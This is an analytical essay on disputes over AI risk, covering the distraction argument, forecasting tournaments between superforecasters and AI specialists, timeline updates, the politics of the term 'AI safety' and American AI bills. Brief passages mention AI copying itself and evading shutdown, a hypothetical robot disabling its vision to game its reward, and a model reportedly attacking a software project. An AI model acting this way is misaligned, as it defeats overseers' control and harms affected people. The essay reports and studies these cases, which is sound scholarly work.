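Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They argue that people and institutions have limited attention, and that extinction gets more of it than it deserves because it is more gripping than a faulty welfare algorithm. As a result, they say, people worry less about present harms, and governments and donors do less about them. Some critics add that this suits AI companies.

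An arts and humanities participant in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes how the second step might work. In the participant's view, writers such as Nick Bostrom tell such wonderful stories about superintelligence that it is very easy to talk about, but this does not make it the greatest risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article also argues, on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people's fear of extinction attracts investment while they ignore people who are suffering now. In public health, *WHO and artificial intelligence* describes a sustained critique of dramatic accounts of AI, which includes the objection that they distract from current harms.

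Researchers can test the argument's claim about worry by showing people warnings about extinction and asking what else worries them.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all from the United States except for 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic, which was either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

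Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. Those ratings changed as follows:

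| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted their results because, with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in the first study was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That fall is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments, but it did not recur in the third and largest study.

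Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large impacts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the team work for organisations that have an interest in finding messages that move people. If they are right, extinction holds the public's attention less than critics suppose, and the argument fails at an earlier step.

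The experiments have two important limits even as a test of public opinion. First, participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, so the ratings did not force them to choose. The first two studies also asked people to rank risks, which would be a stricter test, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Second, participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas a newspaper that runs a front-page story about extinction has to leave another story off the front page. Critics of alarmist coverage may mainly object to that kind of displacement, which a single set of headlines cannot measure.

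### Funders, legislators and researchers

Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the result shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

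These experiments did not study the people whose attention matters most to AI ethicists. Someone answering a questionnaire can worry about two things at once, but a grant committee cannot spend the same money twice. If a committee with $10 million gives $4 million to research on loss of control, $6 million is left for everything else, however concerned its members are about discrimination. The effect on AI ethics depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who switches from malaria to AI safety takes nothing from research on biased algorithms, but a public research council that divides a fixed budget for AI might take a lot.

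Legislators' time is limited too, but they can put several subjects into one bill, and a warning about extinction might lead them to hold AI hearings they would not otherwise have held. Researchers have less room. A doctoral student usually writes only one thesis, so if she chooses misalignment because it is fashionable or well funded, she can't write it about welfare algorithms.

Studying these groups calls for different evidence. Researchers could compare a foundation's grants before and after it took an interest in existential risk, and check whether its spending on present harms fell below that of similar foundations. They could make the same comparison for thesis topics at universities where a safety centre opened. Legislators' staff could take part in an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. Half would receive a briefing on extinction, and all would then divide a fixed number of hearing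 days among AI's risks.

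## Forecasting panels and structured disagreement

Surveys usually record what people think before they have heard the other side's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead asked people who disagree about AI to debate for weeks or months and then give their estimates again. If their estimates still differ once each side can explain the other's case, something other than ignorance of that case must explain the difference.

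In theory, exchanging views should close the gap between forecasters who start from the same assumptions. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must hold the same estimate if they start from identical assumptions and their estimates are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites this result but calls the assumption of identical starting points problematic. Suppose two people agree that a certain test result is ten times as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as if it is safe. After seeing the result, one raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 1%, and the other raises it from 20% to about 71%. Although they interpreted the result in the same way, the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

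### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons.

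Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them. For long-range questions, the organisers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. They offered prizes for good written reasons too. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts more accurately than specialists did, but because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists' forecasts.

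These are the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. The ratio fell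 only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what such a system would do.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing it as ideal reasoners would, especially when forecasting for dates too distant for them to be embarrassed by the result. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Looking for confirming evidence could also keep sceptics from changing their minds.

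The format may also have made persuasion harder. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant could not recall ever changing their mind because of a comment thread. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Commenters also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the groups differed in their social ties as well as their knowledge.

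Despite these disagreements, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

### How the short-term forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have answers. These included questions on four AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

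| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Advances in language models drove all four results, so the results are not independent. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give a factor of about 65.

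The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect rapid change in their own subject while superforecasters expect slow change in everything, and AI happened to be the subject that changed quickly. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

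Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. This makes sense, because correctly predicting that AI will win a mathematics medal doesn't mean someone can predict whether it will kill people.

### Two months of adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up that took more of each participant's time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff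 at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because the organisers gave the sceptics essays on AI risk to read and specialists to question.

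At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

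In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is good evidence that the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding, though some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is also no evidence that it would have failed.

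### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues had collected other cruxes by interviewing AI specialists for *Conditional Trees* (2024).

If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy

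P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

For example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she has to lower it to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

The formula also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can't consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will discover something that would raise it to 1%.

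Here are the median estimates of a catastrophe for four of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
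| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

The METR question was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely but would raise their estimates tenfold if it came, which would still leave the groups 24 points apart.

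The median member of each group found some popular topics uninformative about the chance of catastrophe, including whether AI would soon speed up American economic growth and whether governments would require companies to test models.

The sceptics generally wanted real-world demonstrations of danger rather than more theory. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026 was a demonstration of a kind, although the METR question requires much more. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views have changed as much as they predicted.

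### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups gave closer forecasts when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant thought there was a 40% chance of at least one of these harms in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic thought there was a 30% chance. Both groups also thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

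Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. If the sceptics' 30% estimate came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be less than 3%.

Widening the range of harms without extending the period narrowed the gap between the two groups less. Their median estimates were 32% and 1% for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

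### A standing panel

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Panelists don't have to debate one another, so the surveys can't test persuasion, but they can show whether events bring the groups' views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round, panelists for the first time revisited a question from 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

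In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently take the risk of harm from AI seriously, and their sharpest disagreement with specialists in 2022 was about the most extreme outcomes.

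The panel's early results also show how wording can mislead. The institute asked what share of panelists would describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities of those outcomes. A person who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have seemed to give rapid progress a 25% chance. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after readers raised the problem.

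### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but slow, because organisations take decades to change how they work. They also think people can stay in control of AI.

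Later that year, members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* on where they agreed. They accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more transparent. They mainly disagree about what will happen in the next few years, so events may settle some of their disagreement.

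The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

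The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the odds of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

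These forecasters evidently change their minds when the evidence changes, and in February they published a result that made their scenario look too fast. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and it considers a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 plausible. The update is also about speed, and the tournament suggests people can agree on speed and still disagree about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a laboratory had automated its own research and still expect hospitals and ministries to take decades to change.

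### What remains after the exchange

Different starting assumptions probably account for much of the remaining gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

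The two sides also placed the burden of proof differently. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant replied that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival requires many things to go right. This choice of framing can determine the answer, even when the individual probabilities seem plausible. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 40% chance, its probability is about 1%. If safety needs five independent precautions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the probability of failure is about 41%.

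The evidence for loyalty is weaker. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether figures respected by its own side would change their minds. Sceptics would respond strongly if superforecasters did, and not at all if alignment researchers did. That could be tribal, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would assume colleagues they trust had learned something important. Nor did the groups hold their members to a common estimate. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried concerned participant put it at 2.4%.

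Scholars who work with their opponents are also often reluctant to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of participants clearly reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, and about 41% said it was complicated. These scholars can at least run a joint study and look at the result, which is not possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

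People's starting assumptions can come from their occupation. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction of no change, so people who make short-range forecasts for years may learn to expect little change. Safety researchers spend their working days imagining how systems could fail. Two months of discussion would not undo either habit. The discussion makes it unlikely that missing information explains the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show that the gap would remain if people changed jobs.

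### Who is missing

Public health, impact assessment and AI ethics specialists are scarce in these panels. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) divides its 277 experts into 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. A few of the think-tank staff may work on ethics or health, but none of the three communities has its own category. The adversarial collaboration was between superforecasters and people worried about existential risk, so its results provide very little evidence about the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety.

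Recruiting more widely would not be enough, because some people object to the format itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for public policy. Some AI ethicists regard the choice of which risks to measure as political. They think that asking for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 makes decisions by a few companies seem beyond anyone's control. A forecasting question also needs a clear answer by a fixed date. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to determine whether a benefits office treated claimants with respect.

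People who run tournaments share some of these doubts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

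Other questions might suit the missing communities better. An epidemiologist could forecast whether a randomised trial will show by 2030 that limiting chatbot use reduces depression in teenagers. An impact assessor could forecast how many published assessments will lead a government to abandon a system. An AI ethicist could forecast whether courts will order compensation for people wrongly accused by fraud software. Each could also say how the answer would change which risks they would put first, without giving a probability of extinction.

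## Case histories of letters, laws and renamed institutes

When forecasters debate each other, they hear new arguments but keep the same jobs. In other cases, a research field took a new name, a minister rewrote an agency's orders, or a new audience began to listen, while knowledge about AI changed more slowly. But new evidence and elections often came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell why people began to describe the danger differently.

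### How "AI safety" became respectable

The phrase "AI safety" seems to have begun among people worried about superintelligence. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits it to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there who wants to be sure people can control such a system before anyone releases it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also find that the phrase has referred to catastrophic risks since it was first used.

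The term "AI safety" caught on around 2015, according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* by David Krueger, later a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute. He saw this as an effort to make concern about extinction look legitimate by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The paper illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or disable its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might also throw away somebody's phone because nobody can check all its decisions, try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or use habits from the office on a factory floor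 where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues left out superintelligence because they thought it led to needless and imprecise speculation.

One of their solutions penalises the robot for any difference between how the room looks now and how it would look if the robot had done nothing. Environmental impact assessments use a similar baseline. If the penalty instead compared the room with how it looked at the start, the robot would resist changes that people make.

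Many engineers at the time did not want to hear about extinction. Ariel Conn (2016) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the new paper as a way to ground concerns in real machine learning research. This resembles Gieryn's example of John Tyndall, who chose a true description of science to suit his audience.

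Krueger's account, however, is one insider's reading of other people's motives. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for their timing, though both explanations could be true. They argued that accidents deserved more study because AI systems were becoming more autonomous and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) was becoming more promising.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, also explain the wider meaning mainly by changes in technology. Their history starts with safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. In AI, the concept expanded to include systemic injustice, extinction and milder harms to mental well-being, because AI can cause harms that older machines could not. Krueger's history runs in the opposite direction, starting with extinction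 and adding car crashes later. The two accounts are compatible because Krueger traces the history of a community, while Fearnley and Habli trace that of a concept.

Once "safety" included car crashes, people worried about extinction needed another term. Some chose "alignment" and others "AI existential safety". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the latter. Krueger's fellow research director at the British institute called himself a safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. More recently, another researcher told Krueger that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. New evidence about AI can hardly explain why "safety" and "alignment" swapped reputations.

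AI ethicists have also disputed the term "AI safety". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases and finds that existing frameworks miss important aspects of what went wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the term to cover all harm from AI, partly because a field's boundaries help determine whom politicians consult as experts. Even their definition would leave out much of AI ethics, because questions about who may legitimately hold power are not mainly about reducing harm.

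### The pause letter and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. To support the claim that AI can pose profound risks to society and humanity, its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

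The four women objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they argue that responsibility lies with the people who build the systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds misplaces it. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls instead for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

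The letter also called for outside audits and for liability when AI causes harm, so the two sides agreed on several remedies but disagreed about the cause of the danger. Mitchell also objected to the letter's priorities, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring current harm was a privilege some people did not have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, argued that AI could worsen the risks of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers did not mean they endorsed the letter.

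Signing the letter did not mean agreeing with it, either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of them. Hardly any had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". Many of the signatories' worries would fit within AI ethics, including misinformation, the concentration of power, and models designed for the whole world by a small group of similar people. In the short version of the paper, published in *Communications of the ACM*, all the experts are worried about job losses.

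Struckman and Kupiec were students writing for a course, and three quarters of the people they emailed did not take part, so their percentages may not hold for all the early signatories. Still, the interviews show that a long list of signatures is poor evidence that the signatories share a frame. Some signed to get regulators' attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies a way to justify being cautious.

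The rival explanation, that new evidence caused the alarm, accounts well for its timing. In late March 2023, ChatGPT was four months old and GPT-4 had just been released, and that May doctors called for a moratorium on self-improving AI. But the critics had seen the same products and drawn a different conclusion, so GPT-4 can't explain why the two sides disagreed.

Whether people signed also depended on what they had to promise. Early signatories of the pause letter included three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Two months later, Goudarzi (2023) reported that the chief executives of both companies had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may have believed this all along, but unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask them to stop anything.

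| Public statement | What it called for | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | 31,810 listed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | More than 350 at first |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | 134,015 |
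| Letter from AI company staff, July 2026 | The ability to control the pace of frontier development | 1,224 |

The staff letter was a large change from 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody could credibly have written that in March 2023, so new evidence probably explains some of the shift. The companies' approval also made signing safer for their employees, and the demand was milder than in 2023. Fortune called the letter careful and slightly vague.

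The Future of Life Institute has changed its language too. In 2023 it warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. That October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about present harms and future threats. Its 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, wording an AI ethicist could have used. The institute may have learned from its critics or wanted a broader coalition. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes a letter that Gebru and others had meanwhile signed, objecting that technology executives had defined the risks for too long.

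### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU mentioned fairness, privacy and bias but singled out the most capable models, which they thought could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used the occasion to argue for a wider definition of AI safety. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Brian Chen, 2023) quotes her as including threats to individuals, communities, institutions, the most vulnerable and humanity as a whole. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, she asked, "is that not existential for her?"

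Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats "AI safety" as a boundary object, a concept that lets different groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Harris was promoting, covered civil rights, workers and biological weapons under the heading of AI safety. Chen thought this grouping was clever politics but warned ethicists not to accept it. He feared they would be left administering audits and reporting requirements, unable to question whether companies should collect so much data.

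Britain and the United States soon dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Official documents from before and after the name changes give the institutes different remits.

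| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, the security of AI systems, and effects on society, including bias | Serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the study of foreign AI, and opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |

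Both governments removed parts that AI ethicists cared about and kept dangers that they could describe as threats to national security. The British institute kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, even though *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, and security usually means protection from people who intend it. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the new name, said the institute's work would not change. In 2026, as part of this work, its staff investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. Such research fits under the new name because an AI that attacks computers is a security problem whoever is to blame, whereas an unfair benefits decision is harder to present as one.

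The obvious explanation for the American change is an election. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the new centre as a break with censorship and regulation. Krueger says the administration and technology interests had conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss widely held fears. On this account, the new remit was a substantive change for political leaders, because it reflects a real difference in values between two governments, but an institutional one for a civil servant who stayed in the same job.

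The British case is less clear. The Labour government had been in power for seven months when it announced the new name at a security conference in Munich, three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. At the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Either a wish to stay close to Washington or a sincere belief that AI-assisted hacking had become more urgent would explain the timing.

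Evidence about hacking could justify adding work on security, but not dropping work on bias, since nobody had found that bias was disappearing. British police chiefs had learned of the bias in their facial recognition software only five months earlier. Japan and Canada also had access to the published evidence about AI, and both kept "safety" in their institutes' names that year. This suggests politics mattered more than science, though neither country faced quite the same pressures as Britain.

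The summits followed a similar path, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi in February 2026. India organised its meeting around people, planet and progress, and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. The change of hosts probably explains much of this. A country that buys most of its advanced AI from abroad has reason to ask who will benefit from it, and can give its summit a different scope without thinking that British officials were wrong about the dangers.

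The Trump administration has since changed its policy in response to evidence. By July 2026, according to Fortune, it had spent two months restricting advanced models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. The administration, which had earlier removed "safety" from its AI institute's name, was now holding back products it considered dangerous. It recognised a security threat, but had apparently not adopted the outlook of existential risk researchers.

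### Four American bills

Wang compares two official ideas of a safe system. The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) covered discrimination and other harm from systems in normal use. California's SB 1047 (2024) covered enormous financial losses and mass casualties, including extinction. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other. The three later bills in this table also focus on extreme harm.

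| Bill | Harm it targets | Main requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Precautions before training, including a way to shut the model down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
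| RAISE Act, New York | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in the version legislators passed | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, federal | Superintelligence itself | A ban, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 |

The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, and its political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message, as an impact assessor probably would have, that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data.

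But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models, so his objection to regulating by size was evidently not decisive. The new bill mainly required companies to publish their plans and report what went wrong, and Anthropic endorsed it. These changes in requirements and supporters seem to explain more of his decision than any change in how he defined risk.

A rival explanation is that Newsom had better evidence the second time. After the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency and described how AI capabilities had grown since the previous year. Legislators drew on the report for SB 53. It gave Newsom good reasons to sign, but also a respectable way to change his mind, and the sequence of events fits both explanations.

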